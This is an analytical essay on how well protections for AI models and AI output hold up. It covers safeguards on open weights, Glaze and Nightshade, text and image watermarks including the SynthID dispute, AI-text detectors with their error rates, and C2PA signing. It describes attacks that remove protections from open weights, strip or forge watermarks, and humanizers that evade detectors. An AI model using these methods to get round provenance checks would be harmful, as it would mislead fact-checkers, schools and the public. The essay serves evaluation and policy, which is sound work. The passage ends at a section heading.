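Qi and colleagues compare protections on weights to burglar-resistant safes. One common rating means that a safe withstood an expert with ordinary burglary tools for fifteen minutes, which buyers find useful even though nobody claims the safe is impossible to open. The comparison supports making modest, precise claims about protections, but it makes a short delay look more valuable than it is for weights. A fifteen-minute delay helps a shop because an alarm may bring the police by then. Nobody will interrupt a person working on a downloaded model, and the first person to remove its protections can share the unprotected model with everyone else.

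For the same reason, making an attack harder protects open weights less than it protects a chatbot on a company's server. The protection on open weights has to withstand the most capable person willing to publish a copy without it.

A delay is still valuable if people use the time. Li and colleagues suggest screening all orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to turn a model's advice into a pathogen. If a protection lasted a year and suppliers began screening in that year, the delay could prevent an attack. Delay also helps because models become outdated. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models are only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, so a model whose protections have been removed may eventually add little to what is freely available. Neither RMU nor TAR lasted a year. Researchers had publicly undone RMU after about six months and TAR after about four.

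Even a weak protection can prevent accidents. Companies often fine-tune open models and may remove a safeguard without meaning to. A model trained on data filtered to exclude dangerous information is safer for them to use if ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add that information back, even if a determined attacker could.

Whether a temporary protection is worth having therefore depends on what the developer would do without it. If the developer would publish the model anyway, filtering has little downside and can only reduce the risk, provided the model stays as useful. But if the model would otherwise be too dangerous to release, the developer is betting that the protection will outlast the danger, and can't withdraw the model if it doesn't. No protection tested so far justifies that bet. The developer might not even learn that the protection had failed, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight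 AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists monitoring how people use released models as an unsolved problem.

### What a delay is worth for artists

Artists are worse off in one respect, because they may work in a recognizable style for decades, whereas a model goes out of date. Someone who can't get past Glaze today can keep the pictures until a better tool appears. *My Art My Choice* (2023) presents a similar protection as an "interim" measure until regulation is in place. That aim is reasonable, but the protection has to hold until then, and a public attack on Glaze succeeded within fifteen months.

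The case for Nightshade is somewhat better, because it can help artists even after it is broken. Its makers want to make training on unlicensed pictures so expensive that companies would rather pay artists. A company that uses a detector such as LightShed has to run it on every picture it collects. If the company then discards the Nightshade pictures, the artists get what they wanted. If it cleans the pictures and trains on them anyway, the artists have only added a small cost, and cleaning software gets cheaper with use.

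An artist who relies on these protections also bears most of the risk, whereas the developer of an open model imposes it on everyone. An illustrator who has to post work online to find clients loses little by using Glaze beyond some time and slight changes to the picture, and Glaze may stop an imitator who doesn't look for a way around it. But the illustrator would be unwise to post a private portfolio because Glaze seemed to make it safe.

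## Invisible watermarks: from the first text schemes to the SynthID dispute

As with Glaze, nobody can strengthen the watermark in an AI-generated picture that people have already downloaded, but the AI company can keep improving the software that detects the mark.

### Counting green tokens

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed the best-known text watermark in January 2023. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random, favoring those with high scores. After the scoring, watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding token or tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a bonus to the score of every green token before the model picks. The model can still pick a red token, and does when nothing else fits, but over a few hundred tokens it uses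 noticeably more green ones than chance would produce.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that the original scheme changes its lists of favored words as the text goes on, while a later variant keeps one fixed list. A watermark with a fixed list survives editing better, but outsiders can work out the list more easily because the model favors the same words throughout.

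The detector doesn't need the model. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, gives the test. If a text has T tokens, s of them green, and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, then

z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

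If each green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, a human writer who doesn't know the lists should use about 50 green tokens in a 200-token essay, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the essay has 90, z is 40 / 6.1, or about 6.5, which is too high to be plausibly due to chance. If a student then runs the essay through a paraphrasing program and the count falls to 60, z drops to about 1.6. Roughly one human-written essay in twenty would score that high, so a school could not fairly accuse anyone on that basis.

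A watermark is easier to detect in a longer text, even after paraphrasing. The paraphrased essay is still 30% green instead of 25%. In a paper of 1,200 tokens, the same excess gives 360 green tokens where chance predicts 300, give or take 15. That makes z exactly 4, which is high enough for many purposes. The Maryland group also found that length helped in practice, because paraphrases tended to leave fragments of the original intact. After strong paraphrasing by people, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average, with the threshold set to flag one human text in 100,000.

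Some text cannot carry a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), which audited a commercial language model, notes that a watermark cannot shift a choice that is nearly certain. A model asked for the capital of France has one good answer, whatever color the watermark assigns to that token.

The formula also somewhat underestimates false positives. Under the normal curve, a z of 6.5 should occur by chance about once in 30 billion texts, but an exact count for the 200-token essay gives about once in 1.5 billion. Both rates are negligible, but real writing also repeats phrases, so the same chance match can be counted several times. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that detection by z-score flags more unmarked text than the formula implies. Anyone who promises a particular false-positive rate should therefore measure it on human writing.

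### Marks in pictures and the SynthID family

Images are easier to watermark than text. Goedecke (2026) points out in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that a digital image contains a lot of noise people can't see, whereas readers notice almost any change to a sentence.

Google's SynthID uses two neural networks, one that adds the mark and one that detects it. Google DeepMind trained them together so that the first learned to make changes the second could still detect after ordinary editing. The company launched the image version on August 29, 2023. Google DeepMind (2023) contrasted it with a logo stamped in a corner, which anyone can crop out, and claimed that software could still detect SynthID after filters or changes to color and brightness.

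SynthID adds its mark to a finished picture. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two other kinds of method. One alters the generator's weights so that every picture it produces carries the mark. The other hides a pattern in the random noise from which the generator starts. This pattern affects the whole composition, so small changes to the pixels are less likely to destroy it.

The name SynthID covers several different techniques, so breaking one version doesn't show that another has failed. In May 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) extended it to video, where every frame carries a mark, and to text from the Gemini chatbot. The text version is closer to the green-list scheme than to the image version. The model generates several candidate tokens, which compete in a knockout tournament. Secret random scores decide each match, and the winner goes into the text. The detector averages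 the scores of the tokens in a text.

### Why a strong watermark is impossible in theory

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (November 2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without making the work clearly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated list of changes, such as copying or light editing.

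The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed version answers the prompt as well as the original did. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and that a long chain of such changes can reach the whole range of good answers instead of staying near the original.

The attacker makes a small change to the watermarked text, keeps it if the quality has not dropped, and repeats. This removes the watermark because a usable detector can flag only a small share of the good answers to a prompt. If it flagged most of them, it would flag human ones too. After enough changes, the text is a more or less random good answer. If a million good essays are possible and the detector flags a thousand of them, the chance of ending on a flagged one is one in a thousand. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which watermark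 is in use.

The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A student who wants a good grade will accept any essay that would earn it. But a propagandist who needs a picture of a particular senator in a particular hospital bed has to count those details as part of the quality, which leaves fewer acceptable pictures and perhaps no easy way to get from one to another.

A defender's best reply is probably to deny the second assumption by arguing that good answers are too far apart for small changes to lead from one to another. Zhang and colleagues respond that watermarking itself depends on having many interchangeable good outputs. They also expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as AI models improve, since better models can judge quality more accurately.

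The theorem gives little indication of how long an attack takes in practice. An attack can be efficient in the computer scientist's sense, meaning that the number of steps doesn't grow exponentially, and still take hours for each picture. The theorem also doesn't establish how much quality a real attacker will lose, because real judges of quality make mistakes that the idealized judge in the proof doesn't. It doesn't apply to weak watermarks.

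To test the attack's effect on quality, the researchers tried it on news stories written by a small Llama 2 model. With the Kirchenbauer watermark, the average z fell from 6.2 to 1.6, about the same as in the essay example. With two other text watermarks, it fell from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 then compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 (original strongly preferred) to +1, and the average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09. This suggests the damage was slight, though these averages cover only the texts on which the attack had worked.

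The researchers aimed for an average z-score below 1.645, the cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of human texts. An average just below that cutoff probably left a fair number of texts above it. But a school using it would accuse one in twenty honest students, and with any cutoff high enough to defend, most of the altered texts would probably have passed. The attack came ten months after Kirchenbauer and colleagues published their scheme.

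### Removal in practice

In a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, entrants tried to remove invisible watermarks from images while keeping the images intact. The winners, Shamshad and colleagues, reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with negligible loss of quality. A contest like this is good evidence about the watermarks it includes, and it attracts effort that most published defenses never face, but its results don't cover commercial systems that the organizers left out.

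In July 2025 researchers at the University of Waterloo announced UnMarker, a tool that alters a picture without using any information about its watermark. The university's announcement, *Watermarks cannot deter deepfakes* (2025), claimed the tool showed that "any" AI image watermark could be removed.

That claim was too broad, judging by a re-test that Cao and colleagues published in August 2026. Many image watermarks carry a short message in zeros and ones, and a detector that reads half of the bits correctly is no better than guessing. After UnMarker's attack, the detector still read between 88% and 100% of the bits correctly for seven of eight such watermarks. Only the eighth was nearly erased. UnMarker also cut the detection rate of a ninth watermark, which carries no message, from 100% to 46%. It took more than 700 seconds per picture. Cao and colleagues were promoting a rival attack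 and had a reason to show that the older one was weak, but they ran it with the settings its developers recommended.

Cao and colleagues' own attack brought the average share of bits the detector read correctly down to 53%, close to the attacker's target of exactly 50%. That average is a little misleading because the detector read fewer than half the bits correctly on some watermarks, and those results cancel out others well above half. A very low score doesn't mean the watermark is gone. As Cao and colleagues explain in a test on video, if 83% of the bits come out wrong, the defender can flip them all and recover 83% of the message.

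For one image watermark, the detector still read 65% of the bits correctly after the attack. If the message were 100 bits long, an unmarked picture would match at least that well by chance less than once in 500 tries. A detector that only tested for a mark, without reading its message, might still have flagged the picture.

Visible marks fail faster. OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, and put a moving logo on its videos. About a week later, the news site 404 Media reported that half a dozen websites would remove the logo within minutes. Software can detect a logo and paint over it, so these removals are not evidence of how strong invisible marks are. They do show that many people wanted copies without the logo, though not all of them necessarily meant to deceive anyone.

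### Forgery

If people trust the detector, a politician could forge a watermark on a real, embarrassing photograph and dismiss it as AI-made, or a student could plant one in a classmate's essay.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that, by studying a model's answers, an outsider can learn enough about its text watermark's hidden rules to both remove and forge the mark. Their attacks cost under $50 and succeeded at each task more than 80% of the time on average against leading text watermarks. The impossibility theorem covers only removal, so it does not rule out a watermark that is easy to remove but very hard to forge.

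Making a watermark more resistant to editing can make a simple form of forgery easier, because the mark becomes weaker evidence of who is responsible for the latest version. For example, someone could change five words in the essay with 90 green tokens so that it recommends a dangerous drug instead of warning against it. If each list depends on one preceding token, five replacements affect at most ten positions. Even if all ten had been green and turn red, 80 green tokens remain and z is still about 4.9. The detector correctly finds the model's watermark, but the model didn't write the dangerous advice.

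A watermark can also mislead when nobody has forged it. If a photographer uses a Google AI tool to remove a lamppost from a photo of a real street, the edited photo will carry a SynthID mark, and the detector will report it as "made or edited" with AI. That label is true, but a hurried reader may think the whole scene was invented.

### The dispute over SynthID

In *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, an article for The Verge, Weatherbed (2026) reported the best-known claim against SynthID. In April 2026, a developer who goes by Aloshdenny published code and said he had worked out how the image watermark works, well enough to strip it from AI pictures or add it to others. Google's spokesperson replied that it was incorrect to say the tool "can systematically remove SynthID watermarks."

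The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Aloshdenny admitted that he had not deleted the mark and had only confused the decoder enough that it failed to detect it. Google denied systematic removal in its statement, which does not rule out a tool that sometimes works. The difference between a deleted mark and a hidden one matters to Google's engineers, because a better decoder might still find a hidden mark, but a journalist checking a suspicious picture gets the same unhelpful result either way. Weatherbed, who had not tried the code and could not vouch for it, concluded that it was not a tool that any novice could download and use.

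Neither the claim nor the denial slowed SynthID's spread. In May 2026 OpenAI began adding it to its pictures alongside signed metadata, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Nvidia also adopted it, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*. In late July, Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) reported that people had made more than 100 billion images and videos with Google's own tools. Its headline adds that the watermark "doesn't solve AI misinformation."

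A month later, *MarkNull* reported a much less favorable result for SynthID. Cao and colleagues ran nine attacks on 20 pictures from Imagen 3, one of Google's image generators, and used Gemini to check for the mark. Eight attacks removed it from all 20 pictures. The ninth, which compresses and rebuilds a picture, did not remove it from any. None of the attacks used knowledge of how SynthID works, so an attack designed for SynthID should do at least as well.

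The attacks reduced quality by different amounts. On a combined score where higher is better, the successful ones ranged from 1.2 to 3.9, and the one that failed scored 4.1. An attacker who chose the best successful method would lose little quality.

Twenty pictures is a small sample. A method that worked only 86% of the time would still succeed on all 20 in about one of every twenty such tests. The larger worry is whether Gemini reports SynthID results reliably. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, found that when a user checked several files in one chat, Gemini could repeat the first file's SynthID result for later ones. Google said on July 16 that it had fixed the problem. In January, The Intercept (2026) had repeatedly checked one image that the White House had posted on X. The first check found signs of Google's AI, but the third found that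 Google's AI had not made the image.

All nine attacks produced results of exactly 0% or 100%. If the researchers checked each batch in a single chat, this could be because Gemini repeated its first answer, though a real and decisive difference between the attacks would look the same. The attack that failed is somewhat reassuring, since it shows that Gemini could still find the mark in altered pictures. On balance, the test is good evidence that people can remove SynthID from images without ruining them, but someone should repeat it with more pictures and a detector that isn't a chatbot.

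SynthID's text version has also been publicly challenged. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, a 2026 conference paper, Omidi, Dong and Wang prove that the average score used by its detector is vulnerable when the tournament has more rounds. They report an attack that uses this weakness to break the watermark completely.

How long the image version lasted depends on which claim is tested. At launch, Google DeepMind promised that the mark would survive ordinary edits but conceded that the tool "isn't foolproof," according to TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*. That promise has held for more than three years, and none of the removal attacks disproves it. A stronger claim, that nobody can remove the mark without visibly degrading the picture, lasted at most three years, until August 2026. It may have been false much earlier,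 because one of the eight successful attacks came from a NeurIPS 2024 paper and might well have worked on SynthID at the time, though nobody published a test.

### What a breakable watermark is good for

In July 2026 a picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely on social media. Fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The watermark had survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms. Whoever made the picture either didn't know about the watermark or didn't try to remove it.

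In the TRAILS article, Tom Goldstein, one of the inventors of the green-list watermark, calls watermarking a form of harm reduction and thinks it is fine for a system to "only detect some things." Soheil Feizi, another Maryland computer scientist, doubts that watermarking is a good use of companies' resources and suggests that people may have to get used to being unable to flag AI images reliably. Which of them is right depends on who makes the fakes that matter. If most come from careless people, a mark that survives a screenshot will make many of them detectable, but a professional disinformation team will remove the mark or use a generator that never adds one.

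The effect on people who see no warning is less encouraging. Suppose fact-checkers receive 1,000 suspicious pictures, half of them AI-made, and 300 of the AI-made ones come from generators that add a watermark. If nobody removes the marks and the detector makes no mistakes, it flags 300 pictures. Of the other 700, 200 (29%) are still AI-made. If people remove the marks from nine in ten of the marked pictures, the detector flags only 30, and 470 of the remaining 970 (48%) are AI-made, compared with 50% before checking. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) warns that people could trust content too much because a tool has found nothing wrong with it.

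Removal also makes the positive results less reliable. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of the 500 real pictures, it raises five false alarms. Those are under 2% of the flagged pictures when 305 are flagged, but one in seven when removal cuts the total to 35. Such errors do occur. In October 2026 Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had labeled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector.

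Two weeks earlier, Google had opened its detector for images and videos to everyone (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). The public needs such a tool, and so does anyone who wants to check Google's claims. But it also lets someone trying to remove a watermark test a picture before posting it, and try again if the watermark is still there. A secret detector would deny attackers that feedback, but everyone else would have to take the company's word for the result.

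Watermarks work best where nobody has a reason to remove them. For example, an AI company can look for its own watermark in the text and pictures it collects, to avoid training its next model on the previous one's output. Zhang and colleagues list this among the uses of a weak watermark. Most people who post AI pictures don't care whether a future model trains on them, so most of the watermarks will probably still be there.

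## Detectors of AI-written text: decay without an attacker

Most AI-written text carries no watermark, so a teacher or editor who suspects a machine wrote it can judge only by the wording. OpenAI released a free detector for such text on January 31, 2023, two months after ChatGPT, and withdrew it less than six months later.

OpenAI's classifier for AI-written text flagged 26% of the AI-written texts in a test set and 9% of the human-written ones (*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, 2023). The company warned that the classifier was very unreliable on short texts, was sometimes confidently wrong, and should not be the main basis for a decision. On launch day, Fortune (2023) quoted Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, as saying that it "will be wrong sometimes."

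Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through the tool, and AI wrote 100 of them. The tool flags 26 of those 100 and 81 of the 900 human essays. Only 26 of the 107 flags (24%) are correct, so a teacher who accused every flagged student would be wrong about three times out of four. The absence of a flag is even less informative. AI wrote 74 of the 893 unflagged essays, or about 8%, compared with 10% of all the essays.

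On July 20, 2023, OpenAI added a note to its announcement saying that the tool was no longer available because of its "low rate of accuracy." It did so with little fanfare, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns*. OpenAI had published the poor figures itself on the day it released the tool, so this wasn't a break like those of the jailbreak filters.

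### How a detector works without a watermark

To build its detector, OpenAI collected human texts, had language models write on the same topics, and fine-tuned another model to tell the two apart. A classifier like this learns the patterns typical of the particular models whose text it was trained on.

Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. From a language model's scores for each token, software can calculate how likely the model would have been to produce a given passage. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, found that small changes to a model's own text usually make it less likely, whereas changes to human text can move the probability either way. Their method makes up to 100 slightly altered copies of a passage x and calculates

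d(x) = log p(x) − average log p(altered copies)

where p is the probability under the suspected model. If log p(x) is −300 and the copies average −320, d is 20, and the model probably wrote the passage. If the figures are −340 and −341, d is only 1, and a person probably did.

Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. DetectGPT, which needs no training examples, reached 0.95 on fake news articles from a 20-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind. But it works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, and ChatGPT didn't provide them.

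Later methods use an open model as a stand-in for the one that may have written the text. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested two of these methods, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on US government prose that AI models had rewritten. On rewrites by models from 2026, the two scored 0.37 and 0.39, which means they usually rated the human original as more machine-like than the rewrite. The test was hard because the prompt specified a stiff, wordy style. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the same two methods caught over 90% of text that a model had written from scratch, but at most 31% of human text that a model had rewritten.

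### New models, new human writing and AI editing

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how well trained classifiers keep working as new language models replace old ones. They had 23 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites from the model whose output it was trained on.

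In practice, text from a new model arrives before anyone has trained a detector on it. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions. But they caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. A detector trained on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% for GPT-5 and every later OpenAI version.

A detector can therefore keep working through many model releases and then fail at the next one, so a half-life in months would describe its decay poorly. The worst failures came where a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. Text from newer models isn't necessarily harder to detect. Detectors trained on OpenAI's latest models missed almost all text by GPT-4, and *LLMTrace* (2025) attributes the differences it found between older and newer models mainly to which ones were well represented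 in the training data.

Training on every model helps, but it involves a trade-off between catching rewrites and wrongly flagging human text. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialized detectors and counted a flag from any of them, they caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

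Commercial detectors have the same problem. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found that after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of abstracts the model had rewritten, although it was nearly perfect on text from older models. An update in May greatly improved its performance. Pangram had reported at the time that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suggest that text length or their prompt may have mattered.

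Human writing changes too. Ren and colleagues trained a small detector on human sentences from 2010 and AI versions of them. It wrongly flagged about 14% of human sentences from that year and 27% of those from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Retraining on recent human text would help, but few people can prove that a text from 2026 is entirely human. Pangram seems to have remained accurate despite this drift so far, since its estimate of AI use in 2025 was close to that of a method designed to allow for the drift.

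People also edit their own writing with AI, which makes human and AI text harder to separate. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a chatbot polished the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The chatbot was instructed to improve the prose, so it may have done more than correct grammar. The flags correctly indicated that a machine had changed the wording, but a school that allows such help would be wrong to treat them as evidence of cheating.

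The result can also depend on which chatbot the writer used. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that detectors flagged 45% of texts after extremely minor polishing by the older model Llama 2, compared with 25% to 32% for several newer ones.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that the statistical difference between human and AI text limits how well any detector can perform. They measured this difference by total variation distance (TV), the largest possible gap between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts that fall in the same set. If the set with the largest gap contains 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones, TV is 0.2. TV is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

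Every detector flags some set of texts, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Applying that limit at every possible threshold gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The best possible detector would rank a random AI text above a random human one at most 68% of the time. If a school let the detector flag 1% of human essays, it could catch at most 21% of the AI ones.

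The theorem implies that detection will become impossible only if TV shrinks as models improve, which Sadasivan and colleagues call an assumption. They found support for it in artificial data and in GPT-2 models of increasing size, but nobody can measure TV precisely for real text. Mitchell and colleagues doubted the assumption because DetectGPT worked well even on the largest public models. They added that developers now train models to do more than imitate human text.

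Current results support their doubt, at least for ordinary chatbot text. A detector can catch 99% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones only if TV is at least 0.98, and some commercial detectors do about that well. But the figure applies only to the kinds of text tested, and a person who tries to make AI text look human can reduce TV.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can use more than one text. If human and AI writing differ at all, the evidence builds up over many texts from the same source. The number of texts needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it. In one experiment, using two passages instead of one raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

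For example, suppose the detector's scores follow bell curves and TV is 0.2. The best AUROC for one text is then about 0.64, and it takes about 21 independent texts to reach 0.95. A social media account that posts every hour produces that many within a day. A student may hand in only a few essays a term, and if AI wrote just one of them, combining it with the others would weaken the evidence. Longer texts also help, provided AI wrote the whole text.

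### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

Commercial detectors are much better than OpenAI's tool. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching text from four AI models. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established writers and on text from three newer models. The table gives the 2025 results for each detector's worst category of text and the 2026 results overall.

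| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged, 2025 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Human text flagged, 2026 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI text missed, 2025 | 2% | 7% | 4.5% |
| AI text missed, 2026, simple prompt | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI text missed, 2026, imitating a given author | 10% | 11% | 18% |

The 2025 figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold using the same texts they tested it on. A free, older detector in their study flagged 31% to 78% of human-written passages as AI-written, depending on genre, so a school's choice of detector matters a great deal.

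A detector can be useful even if it misses most AI text, as long as it rarely flags human text. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts, and it flagged one. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. If Muse-Glimmer had written 100 of 1,000 papers, Pangram would flag about 20 of them and, on average, 0.2 of the human ones. About 99% of its flags would be correct, although it would catch about 20% of the AI papers, compared with 26% for OpenAI's tool.

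Detectors that do well in tests can still disagree on real text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labeled 108 of 500 news articles human after an earlier version of Pangram had labeled them AI. Some may have been partly human and partly AI, but a reporter accused based on one detector's result could cite the other's in defense.

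### Who gets flagged

Much of the human text in these tests comes from professional writers, so a near-zero error rate may not carry over to students writing in a second language. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of this writing, a figure that *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) also reports. A test from 2023 is weak evidence about today's products, but none of the newer tests described here gives a separate rate for non-native speakers, so buyers can't assume that the problem is gone.

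Flag rates also vary by genre. Epoch AI found that Originality.ai flagged 10% of human-written fiction but only about 1% of blog posts and scientific writing. In Karr and colleagues' sample of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Those flags may be correct, because some authors had probably used AI. Pangram flagged no theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so the field's traditional style can't explain the difference by itself.

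### Humanizers

Companies also sell "humanizers", which rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through one of these, Undetectable AI, and Pangram and GPTZero then each flagged at most 4% of the results. Under a rule based on detector scores alone, a student who openly used AI to polish an essay could be more likely to be penalized than one who had AI write it and paid for a humanizer.

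Wang and colleagues report very different results from a public comparison of 11 humanizers in October 2026. On average, seven commercial detectors gave the rewritten texts a 13% to 96% probability of being human, depending on the humanizer, with Undetectable AI the lowest. The two studies used different texts and different sets of detectors, and detector makers may have caught up with the humanizers in the meantime. Either way, a claim that a detector resists humanizers applies only to particular products on a particular date.

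Humanizers can also damage the text. Each of the 11 services changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most changes were to quoted phrases, many of which were only sample wording. But some services altered more than a fifth of the numbers, and a teacher can prove that a number is wrong more easily than that a student used AI.

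### Rules that depend on a detector

Some institutions already act on detector results. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the NeurIPS conference used Pangram to screen one track of submissions in 2026 and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the track, without review. If Pangram's error rate on scientific abstracts also held for these papers, it would probably have flagged no more than one paper written without AI. Papers whose authors had used AI for editing would be harder to judge, so a publisher needs to say how much AI help it allows before it chooses a detector.

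A rule that names a product may soon refer to different software. On September 30, 2026, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, about four months after releasing it. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting a detector whenever a new language model comes out, and checking that it still catches text from older ones. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide the highest false-positive rate it will accept, such as 0.5%, and then compare how much AI text each detector catches at that rate. A publisher could write that limit into its rules and change products when necessary. Few schools could run such tests themselves, which is a good reason for the regular public audits that Jabarian and Imas also propose.

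AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports that many US universities have stopped using detectors. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) describes a memo from Washington State University, which canceled its detector contract in February. The university had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term and estimated that a 1% error rate would mean almost 1,500 false flags. A third of the AI cases that reached its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" findings because the detector was the only evidence.

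Courts may take a similar view. In January 2026 a New York court overturned Adelphi University's finding that AI had written a student's paper, according to DoNews' *美学生因AI检测误判胜诉，高校反思工具可靠性* (2026), a Chinese news brief. The court reportedly faulted the university for denying the student a proper appeal and for relying too heavily on Turnitin's detector. The brief's publisher discloses that it is machine-written, so it is weak evidence of the court's exact reasoning.

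A better detector would lead to fewer false accusations but would not make them easier to answer. At Pangram's measured false-positive rate of one in 5,000, Washington State's 150,000 assignments would still produce about 30 false flags a term. A student accused of plagiarism can examine the source the university says they copied, but, as Goldbach points out, an AI score comes with no source to examine. Karr and colleagues therefore want universities to consider drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation before punishing anyone. A university that does so can keep using a detector to decide which essays to ask about, even if the detector misses most essays written by a new chatbot.

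## Nikon's signed photographs: a break that the standard could revoke

Signed provenance documents how a file was made, usually from the moment a camera takes the picture, whereas watermarks and detectors help people recognize AI output. Nikon added signed provenance to one of its cameras in August 2025, and a photographer got around it within a week. Nikon then withdrew trust in the pictures already signed, using a procedure the standard already defined.

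### How a camera signs a picture

The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members, including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The camera signs a photograph with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An organization called a certificate authority issues a certificate linking the public key to its owner. According to Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, photographers apply for the certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it into the camera, but an outside vendor issues it.

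When a photographer takes a picture, the camera computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the picture does. It puts the hash into a record with other facts, such as the camera model and the date, and signs the record with its private key. C2PA (2025) requires every record to be linked to its file in this way and to list actions, such as "created" or "edited". If someone later crops the picture in compatible software, the software adds its own signed record and keeps the camera's record as part of the history. AI image generators can sign their pictures too.

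To check a picture, a viewer's software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It uses the public key to check the signature, then traces the certificate to an authority on C2PA's trust list. It can also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that a bank's website is genuine.

Certificates expire, but a picture can stay verifiable afterward if it has a trusted time-stamp, a signed statement from an outside service that the file existed at a certain time. A camera without an internet connection can't get a time-stamp when it takes the picture, so someone has to add one before the certificate expires.

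### What a signature can prove

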